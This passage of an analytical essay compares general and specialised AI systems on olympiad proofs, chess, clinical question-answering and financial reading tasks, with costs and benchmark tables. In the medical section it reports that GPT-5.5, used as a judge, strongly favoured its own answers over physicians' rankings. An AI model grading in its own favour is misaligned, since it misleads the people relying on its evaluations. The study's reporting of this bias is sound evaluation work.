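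AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. DeepMind pre-trained it on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The network proposes tactics and estimates how much work remains, and a search program uses both to decide which lines of proof to explore. Reinforcement learning then required many more problems than people had ever written in Lean, so DeepMind fine-tuned one of Google's general Gemini models to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Training could still work if many translations were inaccurate, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove those statements too.

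AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning took as much computing as one of Google's TPU chips does in about 80,000 days. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own, different chips, that would cost about $3.8 million, or 13 times the published figure for R1. For the hardest problems, DeepMind in effect also made a new specialist for each one. It generated many variations on the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained AlphaProof on those before it tried the original again.

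The next table shows how AlphaProof's results improved with more computing. The dollar figures use the same rate of $2 an hour and exclude the main training. The olympiad problems are the non-geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO). The Putnam is a North American contest for undergraduates.

| Computing per problem | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
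|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | $0.07 | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | $24 | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variations | $2,400 | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variations | $24,000 | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof was fairly cheap to run on problems it could solve quickly, but expensive at the largest compute budgets. Going from 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem cost an extra $21,600 each and solved another 4.4 per cent of the olympiad set, or about $490,000 for each additional solution.

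DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the 2024 IMO. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules with a language model that suggested extra points and lines to draw. The language model was based on Gemini's design but trained from scratch on synthetic geometry data. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. AlphaProof solved three others, including one that only five contestants had solved. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

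That score depended partly on human work, because experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems AlphaProof attempted required an answer as well as a proof, and DeepMind used the general model Gemini 1.5 Pro to propose hundreds of candidate answers, most of which AlphaProof quickly disproved. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions then took two to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

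A year later, a version of DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems without Lean or hand translation. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it read the official problems, wrote its proofs in English and worked within the students' time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs and awarded 35 points. Specialised systems had therefore led for twelve months. Hubert's paper, published in *Nature* that November, still described the IMO as out of reach for current language models.

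This version of Gemini was somewhat specialised. Google had given it extra reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning and theorem proving, access to a selection of good solutions, and hints on how to approach olympiad problems. It also explored many lines of reasoning in parallel, and Google did not say how many chips that took. The result shows that a general model with some mathematical training could replace a system built around Lean. It is much weaker evidence of how an ordinary Gemini model would have done, or of whether the winning version cost less to run than AlphaProof.

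OpenAI reached the same score in 2025 with an experimental model. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had entered officially. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad*. The summary of Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, attributes the result to general reinforcement learning methods for work that is hard to verify. On problem six, the model wrote that it could not find a solution. Such admissions are useful from a system whose proofs only an expert can check, but one instance does not show how often the model would make them.

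In July 2026 two models solved all six olympiad problems. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) identifies them as Celia, from the Chinese company Huawei, and dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. Deedy Das, an investor, said that four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics start-up Axiom Math, got full marks when he gave them the problems himself. However, Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that olympiad officials marked only the two Chinese entries, while software agents based on Anthropic's model Claude marked the other four.

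The press reports do not specify how much extra mathematical training Huawei and Xiaohongshu used. Even so, a contest that took DeepMind days of specialised computing in 2024 no longer separates the best general models from one another.

### What formal proof still adds

Errors in a proof written in English can take an expert hours to find. Mathematicians reviewed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, for four years and were still only 99 per cent certain that it was correct. Producing a version that a computer could check took about another decade. A Lean proof needs no such review, provided that the Lean statement of the theorem matches what the mathematician meant.

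For a while specialist systems seemed secure, because general models wrote Lean badly. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60 olympiad-style problems that experts had translated into Lean. With 128 attempts at each problem, the model proved six of the 30 easier problems and one of the 30 harder ones. Giving it a correct proof in English did not raise the number. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro could already write correct English proofs for more than half of the easier problems, so the obstacle was writing valid Lean.

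LEAP leaves Gemini unchanged and adds software around it. The software first prompts Gemini for a proof in English, then for a translation into Lean, and sends any error messages back to Gemini for another try. If that fails, Gemini generates a set of smaller statements, called lemmas, from which the theorem would follow. Lean checks that the theorem follows from them. A second call to Gemini assesses whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the original, and the software then treats each lemma as a new problem. It stores every proved lemma for use in other attempts.

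Kung's team compared this with specialised systems on the 2025 Putnam, on which the median human score was 2 out of 120.

| System | Main components | Problems solved out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | General model alone | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, 128 attempts | Model fine-tuned for Lean | 0 |
| Hilbert | Both of the above, with proof software | 4 |
| Aristotle | Specialised proving components | 9 |
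| Numina-Lean-Agent | General coding agent | 12 |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro with proof software | 12 |

LEAP proved 70 per cent of the 60 olympiad-style problems, compared with 48 per cent for Aristotle and 5 per cent for specialised models working without such software. The researchers, most of them at Google, designed both LEAP and this test, so the Putnam comparison is more convincing. AlphaProof Nexus, a hybrid of general and specialised models, had already solved nine research problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the researchers report that LEAP proved all nine.

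LEAP is still specialised, but its developers specialised the software and left the model's weights unchanged. In the earlier cost formula, this lowers the cost of specialising, s, and raises the inference cost, u, because one theorem can take a great many calls to Gemini. The developers can also switch to a better general model when one appears, whereas AlphaProof's owners would have to repeat at least part of its training to benefit from one.

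Neither approach removes the need to check the translation. *Magenta* (2026) describes another Lean system, whose developers added a final check for the 2026 IMO. A model compared the original problem and the English solution with the Lean version, and rejected the solution if the formal proof omitted an argument from the English text. The team counted a solution as complete only if it passed both this check and Lean's. They also asked a former IMO medallist to mark the solutions independently. Lean's checker is therefore more useful than any model trained specially to satisfy it, at least on contest problems, but it verifies only the formal statement it is given.

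### Why chess engines stay ahead

In chess, by contrast, the strongest programs are still specialists, and anybody can run one at home. Stockfish, a free chess engine, is rated around 3653. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts that nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. If both ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games.

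A chess program can produce all its own training data through self-play, the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero. Two copies of a network play each other, and the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. Each position becomes a training example labelled with the game's result. Training on these examples improves the network, and the improved copies play the next games. The opponent is always about equally strong, so the games never become too easy or too hard. Nobody has to collect games, label positions or invent problems. The rules of chess are also a perfect simulator, because a game inside the computer is the same as a game on a board.

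Fast search adds to this advantage. A typical chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, and an engine can examine an enormous number of continuations before choosing one. Its evaluation of a position need not be perfect if it can search far enough ahead to find the error.

Reading about chess is a poor substitute for specialised training. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the general models tested, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting, played better than the average Chess.com user, who is rated 611. Carlsen is rated 2839 there. Newer models are probably better. In a May 2026 experiment reported in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro played 20 games against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200, and the final positions were about even on average. But Gemini chose its moves from a list supplied by Stockfish, which removed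 the risk of an illegal move and much of the work of finding a good one, so the result doesn't show that Gemini would be rated 2200 unaided. Gemini's choices did help, since picking at random from such a list lost heavily even to a much weaker Stockfish, as did several other language models.

Chess records in the training data seem to matter more than general ability. A 2023 estimate rated GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 1750, well above nearly all the later models in *LLM CHESS*, though under different conditions. Willison (2024) suggested that OpenAI's early advantage in chess may have come from its training data, because the company had disclosed that GPT-4's pre-training data included game records, all from players rated 1800 or higher.

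Training a language model on chess can make it a strong player. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates that a Llama model trained on chess reached a rating of 2630, which is grandmaster standard, and gives 2682 for an earlier model by Ruoss and colleagues. Results vary greatly with the model and the data. A chess-trained version of Pythia, the model Barnett used to measure transfer, lost heavily overall, and another team's version of GPT-2 lost every game because it kept making illegal moves. *ChessQA* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models beat commercial general ones at the narrower task of picking the best move from a position.

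Rosenblat (2026) gives a smaller example of what one person can do cheaply. *When Smaller Models Win*, an article on the publisher O'Reilly's website, describes training a language model with 15 million parameters from scratch on a Mac mini. The model correctly predicted a human chess player's next move 27 per cent of the time. This measures how well it imitates people and is only weak evidence of how well it would play. Rosenblat advises readers who want a chess engine to use an existing one rather than a model like this.

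In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, which combines the two kinds of system. It connects a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, to a small language model that reads the network's internal view of the board, picks a move and explains it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports these ratings from the researchers' paper:

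| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 |
| Queen, the network and language model together | 2697 |
| The language model without the network | 514 |

Without the engine network, the language model lost all 32 of its games. Queen, which combines the two, rated 290 points lower than the network alone, so it could expect to score only about 16 per cent against that network. The language model adds an explanation in words, which a student might value more than the lost points.

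The difference in running costs is also large. Suppose a reasoning model writes 6,100 tokens for each move, the average length of the mathematics examples that DeepSeek collected for R1. A game of 40 moves then takes 244,000 tokens, which cost about $3.66 at GPT-5.4's list price in March 2026. Stockfish would win the game, and running it for two hours on a home computer that draws 100 watts would use 0.2 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of electricity.

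### How far simulation explains the difference

AlphaProof is a serious problem for one explanation of these results, which is that general models overtake specialists where reasoning and knowledge carry over from other work, and lose where a specialist can easily generate all the data it needs by simulation. Lean checks a proof as reliably as the rules of chess determine checkmate, and DeepMind used AlphaZero's method to build AlphaProof. The explanation therefore implies that AlphaProof should have stayed ahead of general models, but they overtook it.

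Two differences between chess and mathematics probably account for this. The first, which Hubert and colleagues mention, is that mathematics has no single starting position from which everything else follows. Self-play in chess creates new problems of the right difficulty without outside help, but AlphaProof needed a million problems written by people, and translating those problems could only produce more variants of them. The second difference is the number of choices. A Lean tactic can be almost any line of text, and a hard proof often depends on thinking of a lemma that appears nowhere in the problem, so faster search helps less than it does in chess, where every legal move can be listed. Centuries of mathematical writing contain many such ideas, and a general model was trained on much of it.

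| | Programming contests | Olympiad mathematics | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program mark an attempt? | Yes, if the tests are good | Yes, in Lean | Yes |
| Where do new problems come from? | Mostly from people | From people, with machine translations and variations | From self-play |
| Choices at each step | Almost any line of code | Almost any line of text | A few dozen moves |
| How long the specialist led | Months | About a year | It still leads |

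AlphaGeometry 2 falls between mathematics and chess. Its developers could generate training problems automatically, and it solved its olympiad problem in 19 seconds. General models have since matched its score at the IMO, but nobody has shown that they can solve geometry problems as quickly or cheaply. A specialised system trained on simulated data may therefore remain cheaper to run even after general models match its ability.

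The other half of the explanation, that reasoning carries over, is hard to test with these cases because the general models that overtook o1-ioi and AlphaProof had themselves been trained on large numbers of mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Some of what looks like transfer may come from specialised training that is now part of training the general model, with the cost shared among all users. That would still support Barnett's argument about shared costs, but it would also mean that the next general model should bring smaller gains in fields without checkable answers than earlier ones brought in mathematics.

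For the same reason, the chess result may be less permanent than it looks. The chess-trained Llama shows that a language model can reach grandmaster strength when trained on chess games, so OpenAI or Google could probably make a general model much stronger at chess by adding games to its training data. Matching Stockfish would be harder because it would also require search. Neither company has much reason to try, because the best engine is free and a general model that can run programs can run Stockfish. The user then gets the engine's strength and the model's explanations without anyone having to specialise a general model in chess.

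Rosenblat argues from chess that general intelligence does not automatically become high ability in specialised tasks, and that the opposite is closer to the truth. Programming and olympiad mathematics are strong evidence against that as a general rule. He also cites examples without a perfect simulator, including a 4-billion-parameter model that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests of searching for information, and another that did better than the GPT-5 models in a few kinds of negotiation. Small models are cheap to run, which may be reason enough to use them. But the general models they beat date from 2025, and o1-ioi lost its lead in less time than has passed since then.

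## Medicine: clinical tools against general models

In 2023, medicine had a case much like o1-ioi. Google fine-tuned its general language model PaLM 2 on medical questions and answers to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored highest on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later that year, researchers at Microsoft beat its score by prompting alone, using GPT-4, which had no special medical training. Their procedure, Medprompt, finds solved exam questions similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 has written for them. It then runs the prompt several times, shuffling the answer options each time, and takes the most common answer.

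Like LEAP, the proof software built around Gemini, Medprompt made specialising cheaper but inference more expensive. The result is weak evidence of whether Google's fine-tuning of PaLM 2 had worked, because GPT-4 is a different base model. Testing that requires comparing a medical model with its own base model.

### Medical models against their own base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven open medical language models, and two that also read images, with the general models they were built from, such as Meta's Llama 2 models. Developers had trained these general models further on medical text, in most cases research articles from the public database PubMed. Jeong's team gave both models in each pair the same multiple-choice questions and counted a win only if the difference in accuracy was statistically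 significant.

With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical language models won 12.1 per cent of the comparisons, tied 49.8 per cent and lost 38.2 per cent. Of the seven, only BioMistral-7B had more wins than losses both with and without examples, and its scores were fairly low. Neither of the image-reading models consistently beat its base model.

Developers had reported much better results for medical models, and Jeong's team found two reasons why. The first is that a language model's score can depend on trivial details of the prompt, and the best prompt for one model is rarely the best for another. The team therefore tried 110 combinations of format and examples for each model and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of questions. On one test, the medical model Clinical-Camel-70B did best with asterisks around the word "Question", while its base model did best with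 hash signs in front of it. Clinical-Camel won 54.5 per cent of its comparisons and lost none when both models used prompts chosen for Clinical-Camel, but it won none and lost 36.4 per cent when each model had its own prompts.

The second reason is chance. Some of the tests have only about 100 questions. A model that answers 80 out of 100 correctly has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a lead of two or three points means very little. When Jeong's team repeated their analysis using prompts chosen for the medical model and counting every lead as a win, however small, the medical models' win rate on prompts without examples rose from 9.4 to 70.5 per cent.

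*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) is an extended version that adds three medical language models, eight tests based on hospital notes, and fine-tuning on each test's training questions. The percentages below are for the language models.

| Test | Medical model won | Tied | Medical model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
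| Medical knowledge, three examples in the prompt | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Hospital notes, three examples in the prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Hospital notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Once both models had been fine-tuned, medical pre-training raised scores on exam-style questions by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, and it made almost no difference on hospital notes. Medical and general models were both unreliable on the notes before fine-tuning and both did well afterwards, even though several of the training sets had fewer than 500 examples. A hospital with a well-defined question about its notes would therefore probably gain more from labelling a few hundred of them for fine-tuning than from choosing a medical model.

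The most likely explanation is that the general models had already been trained on much of the same material. Public text collections commonly used for pre-training often include PubMed articles, so training on them again adds little. Medical models built on the newer Llama 3 also tended to have lower win rates after fine-tuning than those built on Llama 2, which would make sense if general models' training data were coming to include more medicine. The six-point gain that Doll's team got from German medical text fits this explanation, because general models have probably been trained on much less of it.

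These results apply to open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and to questions with a fixed set of answers. Jeong and colleagues did not test whether medical training improves open-ended advice. They also used LoRA, and full fine-tuning might have produced larger differences.

### Specialised pre-training for eye scans

One might expect general models to have more trouble with medical images, since photographs of the retina look nothing like most pictures online. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, tested this with RETFound, a family of models with 303 million parameters pre-trained on retinal images. The general alternatives had 23 to 87 million parameters and were pre-trained on everyday images, mostly from the standard ImageNet collection. The researchers fine-tuned all the models on four tasks.

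| Task | Best RETFound model | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cross-sectional scans into eight categories | 97.29% | 97.96% |
| Grading diabetic macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) | 99.06% | 99.24% |
| Detecting glaucoma | 92.57% | 93.19% |
| Grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels) | 71.15% | 69.61% |

Pre-trained models beat models trained from scratch by 5 to 18 percentage points on average, with the largest difference on diabetic retinopathy. But pre-training on everyday images worked nearly as well as pre-training on retinal images. Isztl and colleagues concluded that RETFound was worth the computing power it needs only for grading retinopathy, which requires distinguishing between similar stages that are unevenly represented in the data.

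Even that exception is doubtful. RETFound's lead on retinopathy was 1.5 points of accuracy, and a general model with 28 million parameters was very slightly ahead on the F1 score. On glaucoma, RETFound was behind on accuracy and ahead on F1. The researchers fixed the random seed and reported each model's best validation score, so luck could account for differences this small. The macular oedema dataset has only 2,264 images in total, and the 0.18-point gap there probably comes from a single image. RETFound was also much larger than any of the general models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of retinal pre-training from that of size.

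The paper measures cost by the number of parameters, not in money. A hospital can download RETFound without paying for its pre-training, but it has to run a model 11 times the size of the best general one. RETFound would be no more accurate on three of the four tasks and might be slightly more accurate on the fourth.

### The NYU study of clinical tools

Few doctors use the models that Jeong's team tested, but many use OpenEvidence, a commercial service that answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature. The company says that about 40 per cent of US physicians use it and that they send it more than a million questions a day. Its competitors include UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher of a reference work that hospitals have long relied on. In June 2026 two research teams compared such tools with frontier models and came to opposite conclusions.

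The first team, led by Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health, published its study in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article in a medical journal, that the team compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on all three tests. The first was MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions. The second was HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI in which an answer earns points for meeting criteria that physicians wrote. The third used 100 questions based on real queries from physicians.

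The team's earlier preprint gives an idea of the margins, though it tested older general models and had no real queries. In Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, the scores were:

| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
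| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

Claude's lead over the two clinical tools on the exam was within the range of chance, so general models as a group did not clearly win. The results embarrassed OpenEvidence mainly because the company had announced a perfect score on licensing-exam questions. The differences on HealthBench were much larger, especially for completeness, communication and awareness of context.

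Both tests are open to objections. The questions may have been in the general models' training data, and in the preprint an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers. The published article used a panel of three AI models instead. Its peer reviewers still worried that the general models had an advantage from having seen the questions before, so the team added the 100 real queries. Twelve physicians judged the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written them, and three physicians rated each answer. Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak that the physicians' review was the most convincing part of the study.

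OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. It claimed they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it had turned them down. Oermann stood by the results and said the authors had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal and their institution required. UpToDate's publisher objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study. The team had released its scoring criteria and some sample questions, but not the full set of queries.

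### Feng's study of doctors' own questions

On 16 June, four days after the NYU study appeared, OpenEvidence began emailing physicians to recruit graders for a different comparison. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June, had Claude Opus 4.6 reword them slightly to protect privacy, and collected ratings for 620 of them. The competing systems were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search on.

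Each grader saw a question from their own specialty and two answers in identical formatting, without the names of the systems. They chose the better answer, or called it a tie, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. For each system the researchers then calculated

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

with ties counting as neither. OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0 per cent of their meetings and lost in 14.7 per cent, so its win difference against GPT-5.5 was about 30 points. In the other 40 per cent the physicians saw no difference in accuracy.

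OpenEvidence came first on all five measures. Its average lead was 25 points for accuracy, 30 for clinical usefulness and 39 for quality of sources. The study also checks whether the accuracy result survives under less favourable conditions:

| Win difference on accuracy, in points | OpenEvidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | +24.7 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −21.1 |
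| Graders without an OpenEvidence account | +22.6 | −3.6 | −4.6 | −16.2 |
| Only when the system's answer was the shorter one | +17.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 | −23.2 |
| Questions from HealthBench | +14.1 | −9.1 | −2.9 | −8.0 |
| Counting only "much better" as a win | +9.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 | −12.6 |

The third row is the most impressive. Physicians tended to prefer longer answers, which hurt GPT-5.5 because it gave the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons. OpenEvidence was the only system that still won more often than it lost when its answer was shorter. The last row calls for caution, because most of OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy came from answers that physicians thought only somewhat better.

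The graders were also not very consistent. When two physicians judged the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step of each other on the five-point scale about three-quarters of the time, compared with 52 per cent if they had chosen at random. The median rating took just over two minutes, which is little time to read two answers and judge them on five measures, let alone look anything up. No single rating is informative, though averages over hundreds of comparisons still are.

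### Why the two studies disagree

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Source of the real queries | A ChatGPT service for organisations | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real queries | 100 | 620 |
| Graders | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states, matched by specialty |
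| Method | Each answer scored on its own | Two answers compared |
| Full set of queries public? | No | Yes |
| Winner | General models | OpenEvidence |

Each team took its real queries from a product of the type that won its comparison, whether clinical tool or general model. (For the NYU queries, this relies on Feng's description.) Doctors may well use the two types for different purposes. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. The published examples of OpenEvidence questions fit that description. They include what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass, and whether fluconazole, an antifungal drug, is safe in pregnancy. Each study could therefore be right about its own set of questions.

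The source of the questions explains at most part of the disagreement, because both teams also used HealthBench. In the NYU preprint, OpenEvidence finished almost 23 points behind GPT-5 on HealthBench. But when physicians in Feng's study compared answers to HealthBench questions, they still preferred OpenEvidence's, although its lead was about ten points smaller than on its own users' questions.

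One obvious possible problem is the use of AI models as judges. Feng and colleagues had the three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. On a scale from −1 (the reverse of the physicians' rankings) to 1 (the same rankings), GPT-5.5 scored −0.20, Claude 0.27 and Gemini 0.47. The three judges combined scored only −0.07. But the AI judges usually agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, and disagreed mainly about the order of the others. Bias in AI judges is therefore a good reason to distrust small differences on the NYU team's first two tests, but probably not enough to reverse the result.

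A more likely cause is that HealthBench gives some of its points for sending a person to emergency care or for explaining something at the right level for the reader. The NYU preprint found the clinical tools significantly worse in both areas, and a service written for doctors has less reason to do either. Feng's team, by contrast, kept only questions that would support a clinical decision and asked doctors which answer they preferred. OpenEvidence may also have changed, since the preprint tested it in September 2025, nine months before Feng's team did.

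Both sides have commercial ties. Oermann disclosed consulting work for Google, which makes one of the winning models, and shares in three other companies. OpenEvidence helped design Feng's data collection, ran the survey and paid the graders, though none of the paper's authors is affiliated with the company. Feng's team planned the statistics in advance, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and published all the questions, answers and ratings. These steps protect strongly against a biased analysis, but they can't correct for who agreed to take part. Of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed, 1.2 per cent completed the evaluation, and half of those had accounts with the company.

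I think Feng's study is the better evidence about the questions doctors typically bring to OpenEvidence, because it is larger, uses specialists and can be checked. The NYU study is useful evidence that the advantage does not extend to every medical question. Neither study can show that one kind of system gives better care. Comparing two answers does not show whether both are good enough or both dangerous, and a high average score can hide a few serious errors. Ghassemi thinks there is not enough evidence to say that any of these systems improves patients' health.

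### What OpenEvidence's specialisation consists of

Even if OpenEvidence is better for its users, outsiders can't tell why, because the company keeps its design secret. Vishwanath and colleagues say that it and UpToDate Expert AI both rely heavily on retrieval. They suggest that this could explain the poor results in their tests, since retrieval can make a model worse if it finds the wrong passages or the model uses them badly. Retrieval might also explain the good results in Feng's study. OpenEvidence might also have fine-tuned its model, written better instructions for it, or learned how doctors like an answer to be laid out. Outsiders don't know which base model it uses, or whether that is a general model from one of the companies it competed against.

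Daniel Nadler, a co-founder of the company, and Zachary Ziegler, one of its contacts for Feng's study, both worked on the 2023 paper *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, which found that small models trained on hospital notes were competitive with larger general ones. That paper compared models whose size and training data were public, so readers can see where the benefit came from, which they can't do with either of the 2026 studies.

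In Feng's study, two-thirds of the graders were assigned to see only the text of each answer, and the rest also saw its citations. Showing the citations raised OpenEvidence's lead on ease of checking from 26 points to 60, and its lead on accuracy from 25 to 36. The citations did not change what the answers claimed, so some of the extra lead on accuracy may reflect trust in cited answers, or recognition, since a regular user could identify OpenEvidence by how it cites sources. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence to frontier models, told Spichak that its layout and references were part of the reason.

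To separate these causes, a researcher would need to give a general model the passages that OpenEvidence retrieves, have it write in OpenEvidence's style, and compare the two systems. The general models in Feng's study could search the web but had few medical instructions, so the paper describes its result as a comparison of the systems as a clinician would encounter them. A hospital choosing between subscriptions needs that comparison, but one deciding whether to build its own tool needs the controlled comparison, which would show whether retrieval and a careful prompt are enough.

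OpenEvidence has not published what its system cost, but it raised $210 million in a single funding round in 2025 and can spread its spending over a million questions a day. A small hospital therefore might not be able to match the result cheaply.

It is also too early to say how long the lead will last. Feng's study covers one week of questions and the models available in June 2026, and the researchers point out that collecting new expert ratings every time a model changes is expensive. Finding the physicians was much harder than the grading itself. It took about 80 emails to get each one, while 1,156 comparisons at the median time come to about 41 hours of work. OpenEvidence could keep most of its advantage when moving to a better base model if that advantage comes from retrieval and presentation, but it could not count on this if the advantage comes from fine-tuning.

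### Records that general models have never read

The strongest case for specialised training in medicine is for training on data that no general model has been trained on. PubMed is public, but hospital records are not, and they cover matters that medical articles seldom discuss. A 2025 study of hospital operations by Jiang, Chen and colleagues found a large benefit from training on such records for tasks such as predicting whether a patient will soon be readmitted. A frontier model may be able to reproduce everything in the textbooks about heart failure and still have little information about how one hospital writes its notes, discharges its patients or deals with insurers.

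That study also came from NYU Langone, and Oermann worked on it. His group has therefore published evidence favouring general models for medical questions and specialised ones for hospital operations. The two results are compatible, and Barnett's transfer gap may explain the difference. The gap is probably small for exam questions, because so much of the relevant text is public, and further general training keeps helping. It is probably larger for one hospital's records, although nobody has measured either gap with Barnett's method.

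Jeong's results on hospital notes are consistent with this. Most of the medical models in those tests were trained on research articles, not hospital records, so their ties with general models show that such articles are poor preparation for notes. The results also show that a modest number of labelled notes can help a lot when the question is narrow, such as whether the patient has asthma. Predicting a readmission is harder because the signs may be scattered through years of records.

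For predictions of this kind, a hospital's ordinary records also supply the most valuable training data. The records eventually show whether each patient came back, so a hospital that wants to specialise a model can label past cases without paying a doctor to judge them. It must also protect patients' privacy, prepare the data and test the system, and the resulting model may not work in a hospital with different practices. Clinical advice, by contrast, still needs expert graders, and Feng's physicians often disagreed.

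## Finance and law: training on private expert judgement

Financial and legal companies also hold archives that general models have mostly not been trained on. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, was one of the first to train a large language model on its own archive. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that the company trained from scratch on 569 billion tokens. The tokens came from a collection of roughly half financial and half general text, because Bloomberg wanted a model that excelled at finance without being poor at everything else.

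The collection was less private than Bloomberg's forty years of curating financial documents might suggest. Of its 363 billion financial tokens, 298 billion came from websites, and only 5 billion were news and analysis by the company's own staff.

*FinGPT* (2023) estimates that training BloombergGPT took 650,000 GPU-hours and cost $2.67 million. DeepSeek-V3's published cost was about twice that, but by the earlier rule of thumb its training took about 19 times as much computation, and other companies can now download the model. BloombergGPT beat earlier models on financial tasks by wide margins, but its paper came out in the same month as GPT-4 and did not compare the two. Bloomberg released neither the model nor the data. The financial documents used for training ended in July 2022, and *FinGPT* warned that such a model soon goes out of date and is expensive to retrain.

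### Bridgewater's reading tasks

The hedge fund Bridgewater started with a general model instead. It worked with Thinking Machines, the company behind the LoRA experiments, to automate part of its investors' daily work, deciding what to read. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on six tasks.

Three of the tasks require a judgement about relevance. The model has to decide whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going, and whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question. The other three involve boilerplate, the standard text that readers skip. In two of them, the model has to find where the boilerplate begins, first in a document and then in an email. In the third, it has to identify research reports that are all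 boilerplate and mark the last page of new analysis in the others.

Investors find these tasks easy but have trouble explaining how they do them. In one example, an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland was irrelevant to US markets, while one about his threat of new tariffs on China was highly relevant, although both mix geopolitics with finance.

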